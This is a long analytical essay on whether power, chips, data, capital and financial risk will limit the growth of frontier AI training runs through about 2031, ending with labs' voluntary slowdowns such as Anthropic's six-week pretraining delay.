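Power now looks like less of a limit on training runs than it did in 2024, when Epoch AI thought the best-supplied US company might gather 8 gigawatts for one distributed run by 2030. Some outside forecasters already expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, and OpenAI expects to pass 10 gigawatts in 2027. These totals include capacity for serving customers, so not all of the power could go to one run. The largest single sites are approaching one gigawatt. If their power keeps doubling every ten months, they will reach five gigawatts around the end of 2028.

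Chip supply is growing in the upper half of the range Epoch AI expected. Epoch AI assumed that yearly production would grow by 30–100% a year and that chips would get 44% faster each year, so the computing power produced each year would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold. It has grown 2.5-fold. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly two-thirds of them in that year. If yearly sales keep growing 2.5-fold, the total would reach about 860 million by the end of 2029. The largest training run could then use about 225 million if, as Epoch AI assumed, it could use 26% of the world's chips. That is more than twice Epoch AI's central estimate of 100 million. At 1.9-fold growth, the run could use about 93 million.

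Even the slower rate leaves far more chips than the 20 million needed for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The faster rate requires chip spending to keep growing by about 70% a year.

Data is still the most uncertain limit, since it depends on how well images, video and synthetic text can replace ordinary text. More spending can help. Epoch AI calculated that a developer might produce enough good synthetic data by using about as much compute to generate it as to train on it. This would halve the size of the training run a given budget could buy, but the shortage of data would no longer set a fixed limit on training runs. Epoch AI called the calculation very speculative because no developer had shown that the method worked at that scale.

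Latency is the time that chips spend waiting for signals from one another. A model must finish one batch of text before it starts the next, and each batch passes through the model's layers in order. Beyond a certain point, adding chips no longer speeds this up, so a training run of fixed length has a maximum size. Better connections between chips raise that maximum, but more of the same equipment doesn't. Epoch AI based its 2024 estimate of the maximum on groups of eight tightly linked chips, whereas Nvidia's current racks link 72. The true maximum is therefore probably higher than the estimate, which was already at least 15 times the size of the forecast run.

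The largest training run would need to grow only threefold a year from Grok 4's level to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. The forecast therefore looks physically achievable, and even somewhat cautious about power and chips. It covered memory in much less detail, assuming that it would grow at about the same rate as packaging. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* later reached a similar conclusion and listed changes in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown.

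### Is money or hardware the scarce input?

Some people in the industry think money is the main shortage. "Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck", an article in the partner content section of The Information, cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost $50 billion. It also cites a McKinsey projection that demand will reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. Building that much could cost nearly $7 trillion.

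The executives quoted in the article give a weaker version of the argument. They work for Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which borrow heavily to buy chips and rent them out. CoreWeave's Nick Robbins said there would always be money for projects with investment-grade customers. Charles Fisher of Lambda said the problem could be timing more than capital, because data centres take years to build and customers arrive much sooner. Capital may well be scarce for a small cloud company whose customers have poor credit, but that doesn't mean it is scarce for the largest buyers.

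Alderson argues that delays blamed on finance really come from shortages of power, memory, chips and construction workers. Prices support this view, as does the fact that memory makers have sold everything they can make and customers are offering to pay for new factories. If money were the main limit, chip and memory makers would have unsold products and would be lending to customers to sell them. Suppliers such as Broadcom do help Anthropic borrow, but the chips needed are still scarce.

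Some of Alderson's numbers are less convincing. He thinks memory supply limits AI infrastructure to about 15 gigawatts until 2027. If he means the worldwide total, his figure is too low, because Epoch AI estimated in July 2026 that AI computing already drew tens of gigawatts.

Demand also seems to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to generate them with a given model grows 3.4-fold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to capacity nearly triples every year. The levels of both are very uncertain, though. Epoch AI puts capacity on Nvidia's Blackwell chips at between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on how much text the model must read, and demand at between 200 million and 4 billion. Capacity can also grow without new chips. According to Epoch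 AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Hardware was probably scarcer than money for the leading labs in 2026. But a hardware shortage also makes each new site more expensive. If memory and server prices keep rising, a lab could reach its borrowing limit sooner, even with lenders just as willing to lend.

### When demand lasts

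When demand stays high, higher prices can lead to greater supply. The packaging shortage is the best example. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity for two years, and the bottleneck moved to memory. Other chips can also fill part of the gap. The total computing power of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, which is more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful TPU models.

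Power supply has also grown quickly before. The United States added about 250 gigawatts of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010. Epoch AI thinks suppliers could add 100 gigawatts for AI if they planned three to five years ahead.

The spending boom has clearly increased the number of chips, but any effect so far on how fast they improve is too small to detect. Larger sales give Nvidia and its rivals more money for research and more reason to release new designs quickly. However, according to the estimate Epoch AI used in 2024, performance per dollar was already growing 1.41-fold a year before the boom, doubling about every two years. The rate since 2023 has been 1.49-fold a year, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

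The timing of investment therefore matters almost as much as its size. In the illustrative table, a sudden doubling of spending buys 15% more computing power when the elasticity is 0.25. Once suppliers have had time to expand and the elasticity is 4, the same doubling buys 74% more. A funder who commits money two or three years ahead, and bears some of the risk of building new factories, will get much more computing power for it than one who buys chips at short notice.

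## How long can spending grow faster than the economy?

If AI capex keeps growing about 70% a year, it will pass 3% of world output around the end of 2028. No earlier US infrastructure boom appears to have averaged that large a share of the US economy. Spending on the largest training runs can grow faster than capex for a few years, because each run uses only a small part of the industry's chips, but after that it is subject to the same limit.

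### Two projections

The table starts from the $1.6 billion run of 10²⁷ FLOP and from industry capex of about $1 trillion a year. The cost of a run grows either 2.4-fold or 3.5-fold a year, the two estimates of past growth in training costs. Capex grows either 1.7-fold a year, the hyperscalers' recent rate, or 2.5-fold, close to what the labs may eventually need. The percentages assume world output of $110 trillion in 2026, growing 5% a year in cash terms.

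| Year | Run, 2.4-fold | Run, 3.5-fold | Capex, 1.7-fold | Capex, 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion | $1.0 trillion (0.9%) | $1.0 trillion (0.9%) |
| 2027 | $3.8 billion | $5.6 billion | $1.7 trillion (1.5%) | $2.5 trillion (2.2%) |
| 2028 | $9.2 billion | $20 billion | $2.9 trillion (2.4%) | $6.3 trillion (5.2%) |
| 2029 | $22 billion | $69 billion | $4.9 trillion (3.9%) | $16 trillion (12%) |
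| 2030 | $53 billion | $240 billion | $8.4 trillion (6.2%) | $39 trillion (29%) |
| 2031 | $127 billion | $840 billion | $14 trillion (10%) | $98 trillion (70%) |

At 2.5-fold growth, capex passes a tenth of world output within three years. At 1.7-fold growth, it takes until 2031.

An $840 billion training run in 2031 would cost only 0.6% of world output. The cluster it needs would cost $15 trillion, or about a tenth of world output, because buying a cluster costs about 18 times as much as using it for three months. On the slower path, the 2031 cluster would cost $2.3 trillion, and a cluster would not cost a tenth of world output until 2033 or 2034.

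A tenth is an arbitrary threshold, but the choice makes little difference to the date. At 3.5-fold growth, spending reaches a ceiling twice as high only seven months later. At 1.7-fold growth, the delay is about 17 months.

### Why a run can outgrow the industry

The cluster for the 2026 run would cost about $29 billion, or 3% of one year's industry capex. If the cost of a cluster grows 3.5-fold a year and capex grows 1.7-fold, that percentage roughly doubles every year, and in 2031 the cluster for one run would cost more than the industry's capex for that year. If the cost of a cluster grows 2.4-fold a year instead, its cost would not exceed annual capex until 2037. Chips last several years, so a developer could delay reaching this limit by assembling a cluster from more than one year's purchases, but could not avoid it indefinitely.

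Until then, a lab can enlarge its training runs by using more of its own computing power for them, or by taking chips that other companies would have used. How far the second method can go depends on how much of the world's computing power the labs already have.

Josh You's estimate for Epoch AI that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the total at the end of 2025 depends on how quickly companies install new chips. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then were working, and if it takes six months, about 12 million were. In September, Epoch AI published estimates for five labs:

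| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

On these figures, OpenAI and Anthropic had 18% of the world's working AI chips, or 24% with the longer installation time.

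OpenAI's figure is fairly reliable. It is based on the power the company says its data centres use, and a separate calculation from its cloud bill gives nearly the same answer, 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) adds that both labs' figures could change by 10–25% depending on whether one counts the chips that cloud companies use to offer the labs' models to their own customers.

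At recent growth rates, the two companies' share would reach about 80% in three to five years. But other labs are also trying to expand. The five labs in the table together had 38% of the total. If all five grew fourfold a year while the total tripled, their combined share would reach 100% in a little over three years, or in two years if the total grew only 2.5-fold.

In practice, growth would slow before the labs had every chip, because other companies hold much of the supply under long contracts, and Google and Meta need many chips to choose the advertisements and posts they show. OpenAI's forecast for 2027 already implies somewhat slower growth. If it has 12 gigawatts at the end of that year, its power capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, after tripling in both 2024 and 2025.

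Once the labs cannot increase their share, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's. Josh You estimates that fourfold growth would then require capex to more than double every year. Chips give 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, so spending must supply the rest:

> 4 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 2.7

Going from threefold to fourfold growth would be even more expensive in the first year. If the world's stock of computing power has just tripled, two-thirds of it is new. To quadruple it the next year, manufacturers would have to add three times the existing stock, which is 4.5 times what they added the year before. Even with better chips, capex would have to triple that year.

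Josh You assumes capex of $1 trillion in 2027. If capex then grew 2.7-fold a year, it would pass a tenth of world output in 2030. Josh You concludes that such growth is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

### What analysts expect

Financial analysts instead expect growth to slow sharply. The consensus forecast published by the investment company Vanguard has hyperscaler capex rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. Annual growth falls from 87% in 2026 to about 40% in 2027, and then to around 3%. Capex in 2030 would be 0.9% of world output, up from 0.7% in 2026.

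On that path, training runs could not keep growing at their old rate for long. At 3.5-fold growth, the cluster for the largest run of 2029 would cost $1.2 trillion, as much as all five hyperscalers combined would spend that year. At 2.4-fold growth, the cost of the largest run's cluster would not match their combined annual spending until about 2030.

The consensus forecast is probably too low. Analysts underestimated capex for 2026 by hundreds of billions of dollars, and Goldman Sachs already expects $1.4 trillion in 2028. But even if capex in 2030 were twice the consensus forecast, it would have grown only 33% a year from 2026, too slow to continue the trend. Growth of 70% a year would take the five companies' capex to $6.5 trillion in 2030.

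### Railways, telecoms and AI

US spending on data centres and the computing and communications equipment inside them has reached about 2½% of GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year, according to Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*. That is already more than the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects the boom to become larger relative to the economy than any of its predecessors:

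| Boom | Period | Average yearly investment, share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1870–1890 | 2.2% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 1.1% |
| AI (projected) | 2025–2032 | 3.6% |

The historical figures are rough. Those for electrification and highways come from a draft that Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March 2026, when the telecoms figure was 0.8% and the AI projection 2.8%. He also warns that the figures do not all measure investment in the same way, and that the one for railways may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock (reported in EconoTimes (2026), *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share*). The historian Liaquat Ahamed puts the railway boom of the 1870s at 2–3% of GDP (Ahamed (2026), in *The AI spending boom terrifies me*). AI investment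 is therefore about as large now as the railway boom was, and would be clearly larger if the projection came true.

Van Nieuwerburgh's projection does not require spending to keep growing quickly. Its total of $10.3 trillion over eight years averages $1.3 trillion a year, slightly above the level at which analysts expect the hyperscalers' spending to stop growing. The total covers 183 gigawatts of new US capacity completed by 2032 and some of the spending on another 117 gigawatts that would open later. Van Nieuwerburgh also assumes that developers will never finish 227 gigawatts of planned capacity. So AI could become the largest infrastructure boom in American history even if capex barely grew after 2027.

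AI may already be crowding out other investment. Furman finds that US private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell 13% after adjusting for costs. AI may not have caused all of this, but economists would expect such declines in an economy near full employment, where extra demand leads the central bank to raise interest rates and other borrowers build less. If total investment stayed the same, raising AI investment from 2½% to 10% of GDP would cut all other investment by American businesses and households by almost half.

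Imports have reduced the effect so far. Furman assumes that imports account for 75% of the extra data-centre spending, including close to 90% of the spending on computers, so foreign factories do most of the work of making the equipment. That helps the United States, but the world as a whole cannot import. At 1.7-fold growth, AI capex would reach almost 4% of world output in 2029, a larger share than any of these booms took of a single country's economy. Growth could continue beyond that point, but these booms give no reason to expect it.

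### Earlier forecasts of a limit

Researchers have predicted before that funding for AI would run out. Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (July 2018) started from OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest experiments was growing about tenfold a year. The price of computing fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, had cost about $10 million, including earlier experiments.

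Carey then set two ceilings on spending. A private company might spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP. The trend would reach the private ceiling in 2022 or early 2023 and the government ceiling between 2023 and 2024. A thousandfold improvement from specialised hardware would delay both dates by three or four years.

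No experiment came close to either sum. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had an amortised training cost of $40 million, one five-hundredth of the private ceiling. The growth Carey was extrapolating had already slowed around 2018. This is consistent with the forecast, because Carey described its dates as upper bounds on how long the trend could last.

In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser made a similar calculation in CSET's *AI and Compute*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. They assumed that training compute would double every 3.4 months and asked when one model would cost as much as the entire US GDP:

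| Assumption about computing per dollar | Date |
|---|---|
| No improvement | June 2026 |
| Doubles every four years | November 2026 |
| Doubles every two years | May 2027 |

Chips would run short even earlier. By the end of 2025, training a single model would take every chip in every data centre for three years. Even if the estimate of the chip supply were ten times too low, that would delay the date by only a year.

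The first two dates have passed, and the most expensive run with a published estimate cost about $500 million, less than a sixty-thousandth of US GDP. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break, and suggested that the slowdown might already have begun because GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG had fallen below the trend. They were right about the slowdown, but wrong to conclude from it that progress would rely far more on efficiency than on "massive increases in compute usage". Training Grok 4 used 24 times as much compute as training GPT-4 and cost more than 12 times as much. An exponential trend that is too steep to last can give way to a slower one that continues for many years.

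Both forecasts calculated the last date at which a trend could hold, and growth slowed long before then. The projections above also give the last dates at which growth could continue. If the cost of a training run grows 3.5-fold a year from 2026, it would reach Carey's private ceiling in 2028 and the government ceiling in 2030. Companies can now afford more than Carey assumed, since Anthropic alone spends almost $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. But finance, chip supply or disappointing returns could slow spending well before the size of the economy does.

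### Could AI pay for its own growth?

Spending could keep growing past these limits if AI made the economy grow much faster. Once AI takes a constant share of output, its budget can grow only as fast as output does. Capex could then keep growing 70% a year only if output did too. Carey estimated that the much steeper trend of 2018 could last beyond about a decade only if output grew tenfold or more each year.

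A one-time gain in output would make little difference. If AI doubled world output and growth then returned to normal, capex growing 1.7-fold a year would reach any given share of output less than a year and a half later than it would have without the doubling. To pay for continued exponential growth in spending, AI must keep raising the economy's growth rate, as it does in the GATE model.

A less demanding test is whether AI produces enough extra output to pay for each year's increase in capex, while AI's share of the economy still rises. Suppose investors put a fifth of the extra output into AI, roughly the share of US GDP that now goes to private investment of every kind. World growth would then have to exceed its normal rate by:

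| Year | Capex growing 1.7-fold | Capex growing 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3 percentage points | 7 percentage points |
| 2028 | 5 percentage points | 15 percentage points |
| 2029 | 8 percentage points | 32 percentage points |

The effects so far are much smaller. In *What If?*, Furman uses a Federal Reserve model of the US economy to estimate that the data-centre boom has raised GDP by about 0.3% in total, or 0.6% including the effect of the rise in share prices that came with it. Most of this comes from spending by people and companies, so it would disappear if the boom ended. Even if data-centre investment rose by another half a percent of GDP every year, GDP at the end of 2028 would be only about 0.7% higher than without the boom. Furman warns that the model may understate the effect because it tends to show small responses to any change.

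Lasting growth would have to come from productivity, and the evidence there is weak. Furman sees signs of an improvement but calls them "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, mostly completed in June 2026, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on total productivity has been small. They attribute the recent improvement mainly to causes that began before generative AI spread. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, which leaves room for larger gains later. The same economists note that AI resembles earlier technologies that raised productivity for many years.

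Companies' investment plans suggest that they expect such gains. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter argue that the largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending. From the planned increase in investment through 2027, they infer a boom that would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of conference call on AI investment*, Jessica Wachter explains that this figure applies to AI capital, not the whole economy. Even if the companies are right, total output would rise far less than 2.7-fold. The companies may also be wrong, or may be spending partly to avoid losing customers to one another.

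Revenue is the most encouraging sign, though it can mislead. Slashdot's *Just How Big is the AI Buildout* (2026) quotes a Reuters report in which Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the AI industry needs about $3.7 trillion of yearly revenue by 2032 to earn the expected return on its investment. Reaching that from the roughly $100 billion at OpenAI and Anthropic would take growth of about 80% a year, and the two companies have recently grown faster. But $3.7 trillion would be around 2.5% of world output, and much of it could come from customers spending less on wages or other software. AI companies could then pay for the data centres already planned without the economy growing any faster.

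Better evidence would be productivity growth that keeps rising by whole percentage points while investment outside AI also grows. Construction would also have to become much faster, because an economy growing 70% a year doubles in 16 months, less time than it now takes to build a large data centre. These changes would need to be visible by about 2028 for capex to keep growing at its present rate, because each further year of growth after that would take a share of world output unprecedented in peacetime.

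## What happens to training if investment slows or is held back?

If training budgets stopped growing, the largest runs would still grow about 1.5-fold a year, because each dollar would buy more computing power. Runs would stay the same size only if budgets fell by about a third every year.

### Slower, flat and falling budgets

The table starts from the $1.6 billion run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 and assumes price-performance keeps improving 1.49-fold a year. The 33% rate in the second row is how fast hyperscalers' capex would grow if it reached twice the analysts' consensus for 2030.

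| Budget for the largest run | Growth in training compute | Growth in active parameters | Run in 2031 (FLOP) | Cost in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.5-fold a year | 5.2× | 2.3× | 3.9 × 10³⁰ | $840 billion |
| Grows 33% a year | 2.0× | 1.4× | 3.1 × 10²⁸ | $6.7 billion |
| Stays flat | 1.5× | 1.2× | 7.3 × 10²⁷ | $1.6 billion |
| Halves in 2027, then stays flat | 0.75× in 2027, then 1.5× | 0.86× in 2027, then 1.2× | 3.7 × 10²⁷ | $0.8 billion |

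If budgets stayed flat, a tenfold increase in training compute would take almost six years instead of 17 months. By the square-root rule, the best dense model would grow from 2.9 trillion parameters in 2026 to 7.9 trillion in 2031. Halving the budget once would set training runs back by 21 months, the time it takes chip improvements to double the computing power a dollar buys.

Labs could soften a slowdown for a few years by putting a larger share of their research budgets into final training runs. If a lab's budget stayed flat but it raised that share from a tenth to a half over three years, spending on those runs would grow about 1.7-fold a year.

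Lower chip prices would also help. If all buyers halved their spending and the elasticity of supply were 0.25, prices would fall by 43% and the number of chips sold by only 13%. But a long slump would leave chipmakers less to spend on new designs, which could slow the 1.49-fold improvement assumed in the table.

### Why the stock of chips keeps growing

Flat capex does not mean a flat supply of computing power, because companies buy new machines long before the old ones wear out. Suppose hardware lasts five years, and capex has been growing 1.7-fold a year when it suddenly levels off:

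| Year of flat capex | Growth in hardware in use, at purchase price | Growth in computing power in use |
|---|---|---|
| Before it levels off | 1.7× | 2.5× |
| 1 | 1.39× | 1.9× |
| 2 | 1.25× | 1.7× |
| 3 | 1.17× | 1.6× |
| 4 | 1.09× | 1.5× |
| 5 | 1.00× | 1.5× |

In the first year, companies retire only the machines they bought when their spending was about an eighth as high. By the fifth year, they retire as much hardware as they buy, so all their spending goes to replacing old machines. From then on, computing power grows only because new chips are better than the ones they replace. If hardware lasted three years, companies would reach this point two years earlier.

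Even a sharp fall in investment would take time to reduce the supply of computing power. If capex halved and stayed there, computing power would still grow about 1.4-fold in each of the first two years. If nobody bought another chip, retirements would remove only 15% of the world's AI computing power within three years, 39% within four, and the remainder within five. Chips don't all retire on schedule, but the stock is so young that labs could keep doing training runs of today's size for several years after a crash, provided they could still pay for the chips.

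### How much would AI progress slow?

Models also improve through better methods, not just larger training runs. If better methods kept cutting the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year with flat budgets, compared with almost 16-fold on the present trend. But developers need computing power to find those methods, so less investment would probably slow this progress too.

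*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this double effect. It measures progress by the time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation organisation METR. An AI system with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at software tasks that take people an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

The model has two equations:

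> Y = F(A × C)
>
> dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. The second equation gives the speed at which algorithms improve. It depends on E, the compute available for experiments, and on how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms get better. If E grows at a steady rate, A settles at a growth rate λ/β times as large. When training and experiments take constant shares of research compute, the two equations combine into

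> growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises 1% and algorithms stay the same. Growth rates are continuous, so each corresponds to a doubling time. Because both the horizon and compute had grown at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues inferred that γ is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon.

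In the data for OpenAI, research compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. On that basis, the horizon would double every 21 months instead of every seven if budgets stayed flat, and about every 12 months if budgets grew 33% a year.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own 2025 forecast of its computing costs, in which growth slows after about 2028. AI systems would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after growth slows.

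To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share the same algorithms, so they differ mainly in compute. A single γ of about 0.45 fitted the 30 data points well. At that value, ten times the training compute lengthens the horizon 2.8-fold. But the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models, and allowing for this raised the estimated delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven. The evidence is thin, since it covers only two families and most of the horizons are estimated from other tests.

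The link between compute and algorithms matters more. The main model assumes that only computing power limits research, not the number of researchers. Adding a growing number of human researchers to the model changes the result little, since halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers could change it much more, but the model explicitly excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more chips.

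In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on compute to slow progress only somewhat, because developers would invest more in algorithms. It also expected AI to automate much of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The delays will be much shorter than the model predicts if automated researchers can learn more from each experiment, but compute will still hold them back if they mainly produce more ideas that need large experiments to test. The study makes a good case that less investment would slow progress, but a delay estimate as exact as seven years deserves little confidence.

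### How a credit shock would spread

Investment is more likely to fall suddenly if the companies that pay for it depend on one another. Vamvakidis and Wu of the International Monetary Fund describe such links in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (2026), which reports a review of 14 deals since 2023. In those deals, AI companies raised roughly $300 billion by selling stakes and borrowed another $650 billion, and in return they promised $1.4 trillion in future business. In a typical circular deal, a chipmaker or cloud company buys a stake in a lab, and the lab promises to buy chips or computing from that company for years.

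A shock could start with weak sales at one large lab and spread in this way:

1. The lab's customers spend less, but its payments for computing stay the same.
2. The lab misses payments. Lenders call on guarantors such as Broadcom and Google, which are also losing a customer.
3. Suppliers lower their revenue forecasts and the value of their stakes in the lab. Debt that depends on the lab's future payments loses value as well.
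4. Lenders demand higher interest or stop lending, including to data-centre developers whose own customers are still healthy.
5. Developers cancel projects, chipmakers sell less, and investors become more doubtful about the remaining labs.

Only a few customers have signed the largest contracts, so trouble at one of them would matter a great deal. OpenAI and Anthropic alone have commitments of about $1.6 trillion, mostly for computing. Hyperscalers could pass on some of their losses, because their long leases on other companies' data centres include exit clauses, according to Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site. If a hyperscaler left, the building's owner and its lenders would have to find another tenant in a falling market.

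The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, has become more worried about the AI boom during 2026. In January, *Financing the AI boom*, by BIS economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), judged the risks to financial stability moderate but warned that the boom depended on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations. By June, the BIS was warning that a sharp repricing of risk, set off by higher interest rates or an AI bust, could hit credit markets as hard as the 2008 crisis. Its annual report also criticised poor disclosure in circular deals (Constantin, 2026, *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets*). Some borrowers may have pledged the same assets to several lenders, who could then all claim the same chips after a default.

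The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) similarly calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It puts hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Their debt was about $700 billion in mid-2026, so most of the total is probably lease, purchase and guarantee commitments.

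So far, the financial system has coped with smaller shocks. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November 2026, but the Bank of England found little effect on other markets. In the IMF's stress scenario, most of the world's banking system remains sound, although banks with 22% of global assets fall below their required capital, up from 18% a year earlier. These results make a repeat of 2008 look unlikely, but lenders could stop financing data centres even without a banking crisis.

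After a credit shock, existing sites would keep working, and many of the sites under construction already have their financing. Because construction takes about two years, a halt to new projects in early 2027 would reduce new capacity mostly from 2029. Labs might cut training sooner, because serving customers brings in money immediately and training a new model does not.

### The telecoms bust and idle chips

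In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, expecting more traffic than arrived. Many went bankrupt after 2000. The original investors lost most of their money, but people went on using the networks. Global Crossing, which owned cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, listed $22.4 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. An investor later bought 61.5% of the reorganised company for $250 million. Owners who had paid so little could sell capacity cheaply, which helped later internet businesses grow.

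An AI bust could bring similar bargains. Labs that still had cash could rent chips from bankrupt companies, and if rents fell by half, the same budget would buy a run twice as large. Training runs could then keep growing for a while even as investment collapsed. But a lab that depended on new loans might not benefit from the low prices.

Chips lose their value much faster than fibre. A cable can last for decades, and its owner can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. A chip's speed is fixed, and after five years a dollar spent on new chips buys about seven times as much computing power. If rents halved in a bust, new chips would match the lower price in 21 months. Unused fibre also costs little to keep, but running chips takes a lot of electricity, so owners would switch off old ones if rents no longer covered their power bills.

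Buildings, substations and grid connections are more like fibre, because a new owner could fill them with better chips once demand returned, without waiting years for power. Telecoms companies had large amounts of unused fibre when the crash came, while AI companies still struggled to find enough chips in 2026. A similar glut would appear only if demand for AI fell well below its present level or grew much more slowly than supply.

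### When labs choose to slow down

Labs can also hold back training while money is plentiful. In November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as intended) and the security of its weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy. No particular incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

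Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though the announcement also included other measures.

The six-week delay will have little effect on the growth of training compute. If every later run also started six weeks late, the largest run at any date would be about 17% smaller than on the fivefold trend. During the delay, Anthropic can use its chips to run experiments and serve customers. At its third-quarter rate, it spends about $4.6 billion on computing and infrastructure in six weeks, and it must pay most of that whether or not a large run is under way.

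That helps explain why the delay has very little effect in the model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up its own development, and it does not measure the benefit of better security. The extra weeks would be worth far more than two or three days if they prevented the theft of a powerful model.

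In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei considers a six-week pause very substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that pacing should be predictable and verifiable across all the leading labs.

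Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland expects this to matter more than the six-week delay. If Anthropic continued this practice, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

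Competition makes it hard for one lab to do much more. The employees' statement says every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI did pause its own training in 2026, but only after a security breach.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that developers may have to control the pace of AI to give society time to prepare for new capabilities, according to Axios. OpenAI has proposed that labs agree on limits to what their models can do.

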